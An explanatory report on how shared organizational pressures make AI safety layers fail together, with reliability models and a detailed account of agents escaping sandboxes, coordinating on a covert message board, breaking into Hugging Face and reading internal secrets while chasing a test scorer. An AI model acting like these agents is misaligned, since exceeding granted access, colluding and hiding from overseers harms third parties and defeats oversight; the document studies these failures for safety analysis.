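# Shared organizational and human causes of failure across AI safety layers

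## The safety layers around a model, and what independence between them means

Companies that develop the most capable AI models use several methods to keep those models safe. They train a model to behave well, monitor what it does, and limit what it can access. Each of these is a safety layer, a safeguard meant to prevent harm even if other safeguards fail. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long relied on layered safeguards, and they know that layers that look separate can fail together when something they all depend on goes wrong. One company is usually responsible for all the layers around an AI model. Its managers set the deadlines, its staff build and run the safeguards, and its executives can waive them. Shared organizational and human causes of failure are the ways in which these people, and the pressures on them, weaken several layers at once.

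### Alignment, monitoring and containment

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) lists three of the company's own safety layers: monitoring, alignment and security measures. Each stops harm at a different point.

The alignment layer works on the model itself. Developers train the model to behave as intended and test whether it does, to make harmful or unauthorized actions less likely. OpenAI, for example, trains models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and is improving its reward models (the systems that grade a model's output during training) so that they discourage unsafe behavior. This layer can fail through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without achieving what its developers wanted.

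Monitoring means watching a model's actions and written reasoning so that people can step in when it shows bad behavior that training failed to remove. At OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look through the whole run for data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated stages in this system that lead up to a human response, so the system still depends on people to act on what it finds.

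The security measures OpenAI lists are forms of containment, meaning they limit what a model can reach or change, whatever its aims. Sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, hold the code that a model writes and runs. Network barriers separate risky work from the internet and the rest of the company's systems. OpenAI says it designed these barriers so that one compromised program or service does not by itself open a way out.

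### Defense in depth and the picture of layers with holes

Engineers call this arrangement defense in depth. It uses several protections against the same harm, so that if some fail, the others can still prevent it. The best-known picture of it comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents in high-risk industries. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) drew each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Every slice has holes, which shift, open and close. Some holes come from active failures, the errors and rule-breaking of people at the controls, and these tend to close quickly. Others come from latent conditions, which designers, builders, managers and maintainers create when they fail to foresee a situation, and which can lie dormant for years. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line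 up and let the hazard through, which is why major accidents in well-defended systems are rare.

Reason proposed that safety culture, the shared values and beliefs that shape how people in an organization treat danger, could line up the holes in a complex system's defenses. Those defenses are scattered across an organization, he argued, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all. A poor culture produces more errors and violations at the front line. It also leaves longer-lasting holes, through bad equipment or neglected training. Worst, in Reason's view, it lets managers leave known weaknesses alone. Before Barings Bank collapsed, for example, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not making the books the highest priority, "but there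 was always something else more pressing".

Reason supported this argument with accidents he had picked to illustrate it, and he did not compare firms with good and bad cultures. He also went too far in writing that "only culture" can affect every slice. A budget cut can affect them all, and so can an executive with the authority to switch layers off. His stronger point is that holes in different layers may have the same origin, one that a technical inspection of either layer would not cover.

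### Common cause and independence

A common cause is one condition or event that makes several layers more likely to fail. Layers are independent when the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails.

A traveler with an early flight sets two alarm clocks. If both run off the same wall socket, a power cut stops both, so the second clock adds little. Replacing one with a battery clock removes that problem. But the same person still sets both clocks, and if she has misread the departure time, both will ring at the wrong hour even though they share no working parts.

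Safety engineers mostly deal with shared physical causes of failure, such as a common power supply. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that rely on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. Even a small common cause can account for most of the chance that two good barriers fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and are independent, they will all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the figure stays at one in ten. Real layers are somewhere between these extremes, and a shared human mistake, such as a misreading, can push them closer to always failing together in a way that no change of hardware would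 fix.

### Containment is technically separate and organizationally shared

Of the three layers, containment is arguably the most different in kind. A network barrier blocks a connection regardless of why the model tried to make it, while alignment protects anyone only if training actually shaped the model's behavior. Developers need a barrier like this because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. Developers also deliberately switch off some protections to measure what a model can do. This reduced-safeguard testing weakens the alignment layer by design, so safety depends mainly on containment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during such testing in July 2026, the company's models got past their isolation and compromised systems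 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Safeguards meant to work whatever a model's aims can still depend on its abilities. A model that becomes better at cyberattack puts more strain on every barrier, and the same general skill may help it mislead a monitor. Rising capability is therefore a common cause of failure, though a technical one.

The organizational connection is plainer, because the company that trains the model also designs, funds and staffs its containment, and can suspend it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal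 red lines* (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, although European Union law requires frontier developers to have some policy of the kind. The company also decides how much to spend on monitoring and what to monitor. OpenAI says that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, and that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Before August, the company concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

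The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think developers should now put extra effort into control, their word for securing agents from the outside, ahead of alignment. But they see the problem as largely organizational. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that companies had not emphasized these methods enough. They therefore ask for changes in how companies run themselves as well as for better tools. If they are right, moving money from alignment to control would strengthen that layer without fixing the organizational problems that made it weak.

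Having one organization run every layer also has advantages. After the July incident, OpenAI could strengthen all three layers in a few weeks, whereas three separate bodies would have had to negotiate. It paused part of its training for two weeks, hardened its research environments, widened its monitoring and applied its alignment techniques to more stages of training. By November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented its safeguards as defense in depth from research to release, the company had added a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It had also built a halt system that, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, cuts off the output of frontier research models if the halt system itself becomes unavailable. Because this happens by default, hurried staff don't have to decide whether to do it. But OpenAI still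 conducts the reviews and can change the default, so although the layers are stronger than they were in July, they are no more independent of its management.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

How much do safeguards overlap even within one layer? Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn took up this question in October 2025. Dung and Mai chose seven techniques for aligning models:

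- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined result.
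- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals.

They then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and condition, they asked whether the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. They argued from the published literature and did not run experiments or estimate probabilities. Their summary table marks 27 pairs as vulnerable. The study's text is more pessimistic than its table in three places, and the last column of the table below includes those cases.

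| Condition | Techniques prone to fail | Unclear, or scored differently in text and table |
|---|---|---|
| Developers unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax" | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models that pretend, from early in training, to share human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
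| AI systems that collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Narrow training that causes misbehavior in many other areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Lessons from alignment training that carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

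Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai say this is because all three apply feedback to a model that already has most of its abilities and depend on someone or something being able to judge the output. Combining them therefore adds less protection than one would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only dangerous generalization threatens both, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

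A mark in the table is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate, because two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they left out monitoring and safety testing. For the July 2026 conference version, they changed "safety mechanisms" in the subtitle to "alignment mechanisms", which describes the scope better. The study gives reason to expect overlap within the alignment layer, but it does not establish how far alignment, monitoring and containment overlap with one another.

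The safety tax is whatever a developer must give up to make a system safe, often some of the system's performance. It is the only one of the seven conditions in the table that concerns what a company is willing to sacrifice. The other six concern how models learn and behave, or how hard their work is to judge. A sound technique can fail on this condition because nobody uses it. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule that allows only AI as capable as that of 2010, which would prevent catastrophe but which no developer would follow.

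A developer's willingness to accept the tax also affects how the other weaknesses combine. The techniques with a low tax fail under the same conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification do not fail under most of those conditions, but their tax is high. A company that avoids the tax will therefore tend to end up with layers that fail together. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid it, for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might not. OpenAI spent money on monitoring and delayed research, which shows that a private company will accept some of the tax, at least after a serious incident.

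### An intelligent adversary

A serious objection to borrowing any of this from nuclear plants and railways is that the holes in Reason's model line up by accident. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* makes this point explicitly, contrasting randomness with deliberate action. A hostile person, or a capable model working against its developers, can look for a hole in each layer and use them all at once, so failures that would almost never coincide by accident can be made to coincide. On this view, it hardly matters how accidental failures correlate.

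The objection is right that multiplying failure rates from ordinary operation gives a number that means very little against an opponent who chooses when and where to attack. Such an opponent makes correlation between layers harder to measure but more important to reduce, because an attack takes less work when the layers have more in common. An adversary facing three layers with unrelated flaws has to find all three flaws and escape notice while working on each. If one manager can suspend all three layers, the adversary only has to deceive or pressure that manager. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about software security, where later stages don't catch an earlier stage's blind spot if they share it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) provides some experimental support. It describes an earlier test in which seven defenses around one model faced an adversary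 that adapted to them. The defenses failed together more often than independence would predict, mostly because some attacks were hard for all of them.

Much of what the safety layers in an AI company share is people and their decisions, which can cause several layers to fail together in five main ways. Deadlines can take time from both alignment tests and security work in the same week. Warnings about different safeguards can go unheeded because they all reach the same few managers. Shared staff, suppliers and assumptions can leave the same gap in several layers. Insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to a developer's systems, including executives and contractors, can set restrictions aside. A sufficiently persuasive model may also talk the people who guard it into setting restrictions aside.

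## How much a shared cause raises the chance of joint failure

Human causes of failure, such as deadlines and unheeded warnings, vary over time. A company may work calmly for months and then rush to finish a release. How often two layers fail together depends on how much each one weakens in bad periods and whether they weaken at the same time. Engineers working on redundant software, nuclear plants and offshore platforms have found ways to calculate this effect. The same calculations apply to an AI developer, but most of the numbers from those fields do not.

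### The covariance formula

Let S be the state of the organization on an occasion when both layers are needed, including how close the next release is, how many people are on duty and whether a manager has waived a review. The probabilities that the first and second layers fail in state S are p₁(S) and p₂(S). E is an average over all states, weighted by how often each occurs, so E[p₁(S)] is the first layer's overall failure rate.

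Suppose that within any one state the two layers fail independently. The chance that both fail in that state is then p₁(S) times p₂(S), and averaging over the states gives the overall chance:

P(both fail) = E[p₁(S) p₂(S)]

Someone who knew only the overall failure rates would multiply those instead, which gives E[p₁(S)] E[p₂(S)]. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is the covariance, written Cov:

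P(both fail) = E[p₁(S)] E[p₂(S)] + Cov(p₁(S), p₂(S))

The covariance is found by multiplying how far each layer's failure probability is above or below its own average in each state, then averaging these products over the states. It is positive when the states that are bad for one layer tend to be bad for the other, and zero if either layer fails equally often in every state. An outside layer that the company's deadlines barely affect can therefore add more protection than an in-house layer with the same average failure rate.

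The covariance can also be negative. This could happen if a company kept moving the same engineers between monitoring and containment, so that one layer was well staffed while the other was short-staffed. If a layer fails 5% of the time when well staffed and 15% when short-staffed, both fail together 0.75% of the time. Independent layers with the same 10% average failure rate would fail together 1% of the time.

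The derivation assumes that S includes everything the layers share. If the people responsible for both layers hold the same mistaken belief about the model, and S leaves that out, the layers will fail together more often than the formula predicts.

### A calm company and a pressured one

In an example with invented numbers, a company is calm 80% of the time and under pressure 20% of the time. Each of its safety layers fails with probability 0.05 when the company is calm and 0.30 when it is under pressure.

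| State of the company | Share of time | One given layer fails | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| Under pressure | 20% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | 2% | 0.55% |
| Overall, if the layers were independent | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Each layer in this company fails 10% of the time overall. If the failures were independent, two layers would fail together 1% of the time and three layers 0.1% of the time. The true figures are 2% and 0.55%. Covariance accounts for the extra percentage point in the two-layer case, and assuming independence underestimates joint failure by a larger factor with each layer added. For Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, that assumption gave one joint failure in ten billion occasions. Ten layers in this company would all fail together about once in 850,000 occasions.

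Pressure accounts for 90% of the two-layer failures, although it is present only 20% of the time. Calm periods contribute 0.2 percentage points (0.8 × 0.25%) to the chance that both layers fail, and pressured periods contribute 1.8 (0.2 × 9%). Once the first layer has failed, the chance that the company is under pressure rises from 20% to 60%, so the chance that the second will fail rises from 10% to 20%.

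Reducing failures under pressure lowers the risk of joint failure more than reducing them in calm periods. If the company halves its failure rate in calm periods, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that two layers fail together drops only from 2% to 1.85%. Halving the rate under pressure, from 30% to 15%, lowers that chance to 0.65%. A company that tested its layers only in calm periods would measure a 5% failure rate for each and expect both to fail 0.25% of the time, an eighth of the true figure. An adversary who could recognize a rushed week and wait for it would have a 9% chance of getting past both layers.

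Now suppose the company is always under pressure. Each layer fails 30% of the time every week, so the covariance is zero and the layers are independent. They still fail together 9% of the time. The covariance measures the error from multiplying the average failure rates, so it can be zero even when every layer is unreliable.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) applied the same reasoning to computer programs. Some designers of critical systems, such as flight controls, had separate teams each write a version of a program and chose each answer by a vote among the versions, hoping that versions written independently would also fail independently.

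Eckhardt and Lee showed that this generally does not follow, because some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is hard for every team. They wrote θ(x) for the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x, so x plays the role of S above. The probability that two versions both fail is E[θ(x)²], which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ(x). The variance appears because both versions come from the same population of programmers, so the covariance is that of θ(x) with itself. A variance cannot be negative, so independence is the best case in this setting, and it holds only if every input that matters in practice is equally hard.

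They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition both coins have a 0.4 probability of landing tails, and under another both have a 0.6 probability. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent.

A gap of 0.01 has large consequences for very reliable systems. In one hypothetical case, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of programs to fail. A designer who wanted the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion times would need 17 versions, rather than the 5 usually calculated by assuming that versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee chose these failure rates themselves because they had no measurements from real programs, which John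 Knight and Nancy Leveson soon supplied.

Harm gets past a set of safety layers only when all of them fail, whereas a vote among program versions goes wrong when most versions are wrong. Extra versions can therefore make a vote less reliable if most programmers mishandle the same inputs. An extra safety layer never raises the probability of joint failure in the formula, but it can stop lowering it. If an executive has suspended every layer 1% of the time, no number of layers brings the chance of joint failure below 1%.

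### The beta factor

Nuclear analysts usually cannot observe the state of a plant's maintenance department week by week. What they have are records of which pumps and valves failed, and whether several failed together. Karl Fleming's beta-factor model, from 1975, works from such records. It divides a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of failures comes from common causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect one component alone. For two components:

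P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. The formula is approximate because the two terms can overlap slightly. With Q = 0.10 and an illustrative β of 0.10, the terms are 0.01 and 0.0081, so both layers fail together 1.81% of the time. In this example, common causes produce a tenth of each layer's failures but more than half of the joint failures.

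A β of about 0.12 would reproduce the 2% chance of joint failure for two layers at the calm-and-pressured company, but for three layers it gives 1.3%, more than double the example's 0.55%. The beta-factor model treats a common cause as disabling all the layers together, while pressure in the example only makes each failure more likely. Risk models for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor or multiple-Greek-letter models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). These models have separate parameters for events that disable two components, three components and so on, so they are more realistic for large groups but need more data.

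### Five levels of dependence between human errors

The beta factor suits equipment with a long record of failures. Such records are scarce for people at work, and *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) offered analysts a substitute. In its example, a worker performs a task and a colleague checks it. If both have the same error rate, the chance that the worker errs and the checker misses the error is that rate squared, but only if the two are completely independent. Swain and Guttmann called complete independence "most unusual". They also considered complete dependence, in which the checker misses every error the worker makes, unlikely, and placed most cases somewhere between the two.

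They therefore defined five levels. N is the probability that the second task fails when nothing connects it to the first, and each level has an equation for the probability that it fails once the first has failed:

- Zero dependence: N
- Low dependence: (1 + 19N)/20
- Moderate dependence: (1 + 6N)/7
- High dependence: (1 + N)/2
- Complete dependence: 1

Each equation gives a weighted average of N and 1, where 1 represents certain failure. Under moderate dependence, for instance, certain failure has a weight of one-seventh. The analyst picks a level of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related.

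With N = 0.10 for both layers, the methods compare as follows.

| Assumption | Second layer fails, given that the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dependence | 10% | 1% |
| Low dependence | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Beta factor, β = 0.10 | 18.1% | 1.81% |
| Calm-and-pressured company | 20% | 2% |
| Moderate dependence | 22.9% | 2.29% |
| High dependence | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete dependence | 100% | 10% |

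The calm-and-pressured company falls between low and moderate dependence, and at this failure rate the methods in the middle of the table roughly agree. They differ widely when the layers are very reliable. If each layer fails only once in a thousand times, independence would give one joint failure in a million. Moderate dependence gives about 144 in a million, because under that equation the second layer stops at most six in seven of the failures that pass the first, however reliable it is. Dividing every failure rate in the calm-and-pressured company by 100 gives two joint failures in a million, still only double the independent figure.

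How much a shared cause raises the chance of joint failure depends on how it acts. A deadline that makes each team somewhat more careless multiplies small failure rates but leaves them fairly small. A manager who suspends both layers makes both fail, however reliable they were before. For well-built layers, rare events like that suspension could account for most of the risk, and a record of ordinary errors would be little help in estimating how often they happen.

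For simplicity, Swain and Guttmann let each task depend only on the one just before it, an assumption they admitted was not entirely valid. When three or more layers share a cause, all the earlier failures affect the chance that the next layer fails. In the calm-and-pressured company, a second layer has a 20% chance of failing after the first fails, and a third has a 27.5% chance after the first two fail, because each failure makes it more likely that the company is under pressure.

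The handbook acknowledges how much it relies on its authors' judgment. It expresses the most confidence in estimates for routine, rule-based work and calls applications to unusual operations "highly speculative". Its chapter on dependence deals mainly with several tasks done by one person, so applying it to separate teams in an AI company is a further extrapolation.

THERP's developers hoped that others would test the numbers in its dependency equations, but the field used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, found no documented technical basis for the equations' weights and tried to measure them using records of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. Across eight example pairs of actions, the estimated weight on certain failure ranged from about 20% to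 100%. All eight were above the 14.3% that defines moderate dependence, which suggests that the traditional levels may be too optimistic.

The evidence is limited, though. Each estimate came from one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students. Every listed pair had at least one joint failure, and the estimate for a pair with none would have been zero. Yang and Park also assumed that an action unaffected by earlier errors fails 0.1% of the time, although the students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, the lowest estimate would drop from 20% to 11%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data.

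### Organizational causes in nuclear and offshore risk models

A dependence level shows that two failures are connected, but not what in the organization connects them. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer who studies risk, tried to include that link in the risk calculation for steel-framed offshore oil platforms. A conventional risk analysis computes a platform's chance of failure from the performance of its components and operators. She added the probability of organizational errors and their effects on the components to estimate the benefit of organizational improvements.

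Paté-Cornell's best-known result compares two ways of making a platform safer. Better design review could make a platform substantially more reliable, and she estimated that it would cost about a hundredth as much as getting the same gain by adding steel. Design review can be good value partly because it covers many parts of the structure at once, so a shared organizational condition can strengthen several defenses as well as weaken them. She described the estimates as coarse, and her ratio for one type of platform does not transfer to AI safeguards.

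Three years later, Paté-Cornell (1993) applied the approach to a real disaster, the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* traces the technical sequence back to the decisions behind it, and those decisions back to the organization's structure, procedures and culture. This method can show how a shared cause affected several defenses, but it can't provide a probability by itself, because an analyst who starts from an accident does not see the platforms where the same conditions caused no fire.

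Nuclear analysts have gone further in attaching numbers to working conditions. The Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called SPAR-H for the US nuclear regulator. It starts from a standard error rate, which is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies that rate by factors for the circumstances, including these from the 2005 version:

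| Condition | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 10 |
| Inadequate time | Failure is certain | Failure is certain |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5 |
| Poor work processes | 2 | 5 |
| Good work processes | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Work processes include the plant's culture and the involvement of its managers, so this factor comes closest to measuring the organization. The time factor has a larger effect. When a shared factor multiplies the failure rates of two otherwise independent layers, their joint failure rate is multiplied by the square of that factor. For example, if two people each have to diagnose a problem and their errors are otherwise independent, both get it wrong once in 10,000 times under standard conditions. When time is barely adequate for both, each person's error rate rises tenfold, so the joint rate rises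 a hundredfold, to one in 100.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced the multipliers to their sources because the method's own documentation did not clearly explain where they came from. Both were researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, and one had helped to develop SPAR-H. They matched the multipliers for time pressure to tables in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which give operators an error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis within 30 minutes and 1 in 10 within 20 minutes, hence the factor of ten. The stress multipliers mostly come from the same handbook. Since much of the handbook rests on its authors' judgment, tracing the multipliers to it does not show that they are right.

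The organizational factor has a weaker basis. In the 1995 version, poor teamwork in the crew multiplied errors by 10, a figure the developers chose by comparing poor teamwork to poor training or missing procedures. Later revisions broadened the factor into work processes, drew on other error-prediction methods and cut the multiplier to 2 or 5. Boring and Blackman attribute the difference between 2 and 5 to expert judgment. They also warn that the effects of real conditions may not multiply and that the factors may overlap. For example, a late shift under a deadline might count twice, as lack of time and as stress. They consider the method useful for categorizing and quantifying human contributions to risk, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee valid error probabilities.

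The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a method based on a wider range of evidence, including operating records, simulator runs and published experiments, though it still draws partly on expert judgment. Its treatment of dependence is also closer to the covariance formula. Under the NRC's guidance on dependency, the analyst works out how one human failure changes the circumstances of the next and recalculates the second probability under those circumstances, instead of choosing one of five levels of dependence.

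### What an estimate for an AI developer would need

To apply the covariance formula to its own layers, a developer would first have to define failure for each one. A monitoring failure might be a serious alert that staff did not act on in time, and a containment failure might be a connection that a model should not have been able to make. The developer would also have to count every time each layer was needed, including the times it worked, because a list of incidents contains only failures and cannot give a failure rate.

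The next thing to record is the state of the organization, which might include the days left until a release, the backlog of alerts, the number of vacant safety posts and any reviews that managers had waived. Staff would need to log these before anyone knew how the layers had performed, because people who look back after an accident will easily remember pressure but may forget equally pressured weeks in which nothing went wrong.

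Measuring the rate of joint failure directly would take many tests. In 100 tests of the calm-and-pressured company, a developer would expect one joint failure if the layers failed independently and two at the true rate, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. In a thousand tests, the expected numbers would be about ten and twenty, which would usually be far enough apart to tell. The formula requires fewer tests because it needs only each layer's failure rate in each state. With 50 tests of a layer in calm weeks and 50 in pressured ones, a developer would expect two or three failures in the calm weeks and fifteen in the pressured ones. The developer could run these tests as unannounced drills, with harmless simulated attacks at random times, as long as managers did not cancel the drills in the busiest weeks. This method assumes that nothing else connects the layers, so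 some drills would still have to test them together.

Even good data would quickly go out of date. Nuclear analysts can pool records from many plants that run similar pumps for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its model, its monitoring and part of its management within a year. The developer would also have reason to keep the detailed results private, since an attacker could use a table of weekly failure rates to choose when to strike. Sharing the results with an outside evaluator instead of publishing them would avoid that risk.

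No AI developer appears to have published failure rates for its alignment, monitoring and containment layers under different organizational conditions, or an estimate of the covariance between those rates. The closest published work is Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques and the test of seven defenses in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, but neither covers organizational conditions.

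Numbers from nuclear plants would not fill the gap. The 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm happens to match the standard diagnosis time in SPAR-H, but the SPAR-H figure is for trained operators in a control room with familiar alarms. SPAR-H also treats inadequate time as certain failure, while OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if time runs out, which should end in a safe stop if they follow the rule. For now, anyone who wants a figure for an AI company has to choose the degree of dependence by judgment. For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, moving from low to high dependence raises the probability that both fail from 1.45% to 5.5%.

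## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, traced layer by layer

Failure rates are missing, but OpenAI has described in detail one occasion when all of its safety layers failed. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covers what the agents did and wrote between July 7 and July 13. The safeguards were outside its scope, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI.

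### The first escapes, May to early July

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, and for many tasks it gave them no direct access to the internet. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many agents shared one login to this service, which could reach the internet.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. They could use this improvised message board with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any software flaw. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents on the internet when they should not have been.

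A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the same service during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

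It ran for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the service out late on July 4. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and built a fresh copy without the shared login. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and testing resumed on July 7.

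OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point that the board existed, or understand the significance of communication between agents. According to its own chronology, two groups of its staff had already come across the board, one in May and one in June.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some of which ran for days. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again through a flaw that the repairs had not covered, and had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had used this new message board by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the group posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never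 meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. They went from one such server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped abruptly early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

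The agents did all this to pass a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 probably have no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have just submitted answers produced this way.

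When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had wanted the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the agents' interest in the scorer. They found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed signs of interest in the scorer and 89 showed signs of interest in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100.

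Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The researchers caught the model making errors, expected there were more, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

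### Discovery and response

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

By then agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the company's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected this activity with the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day. The attack came more than six weeks after the first internal sighting.

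### Alignment

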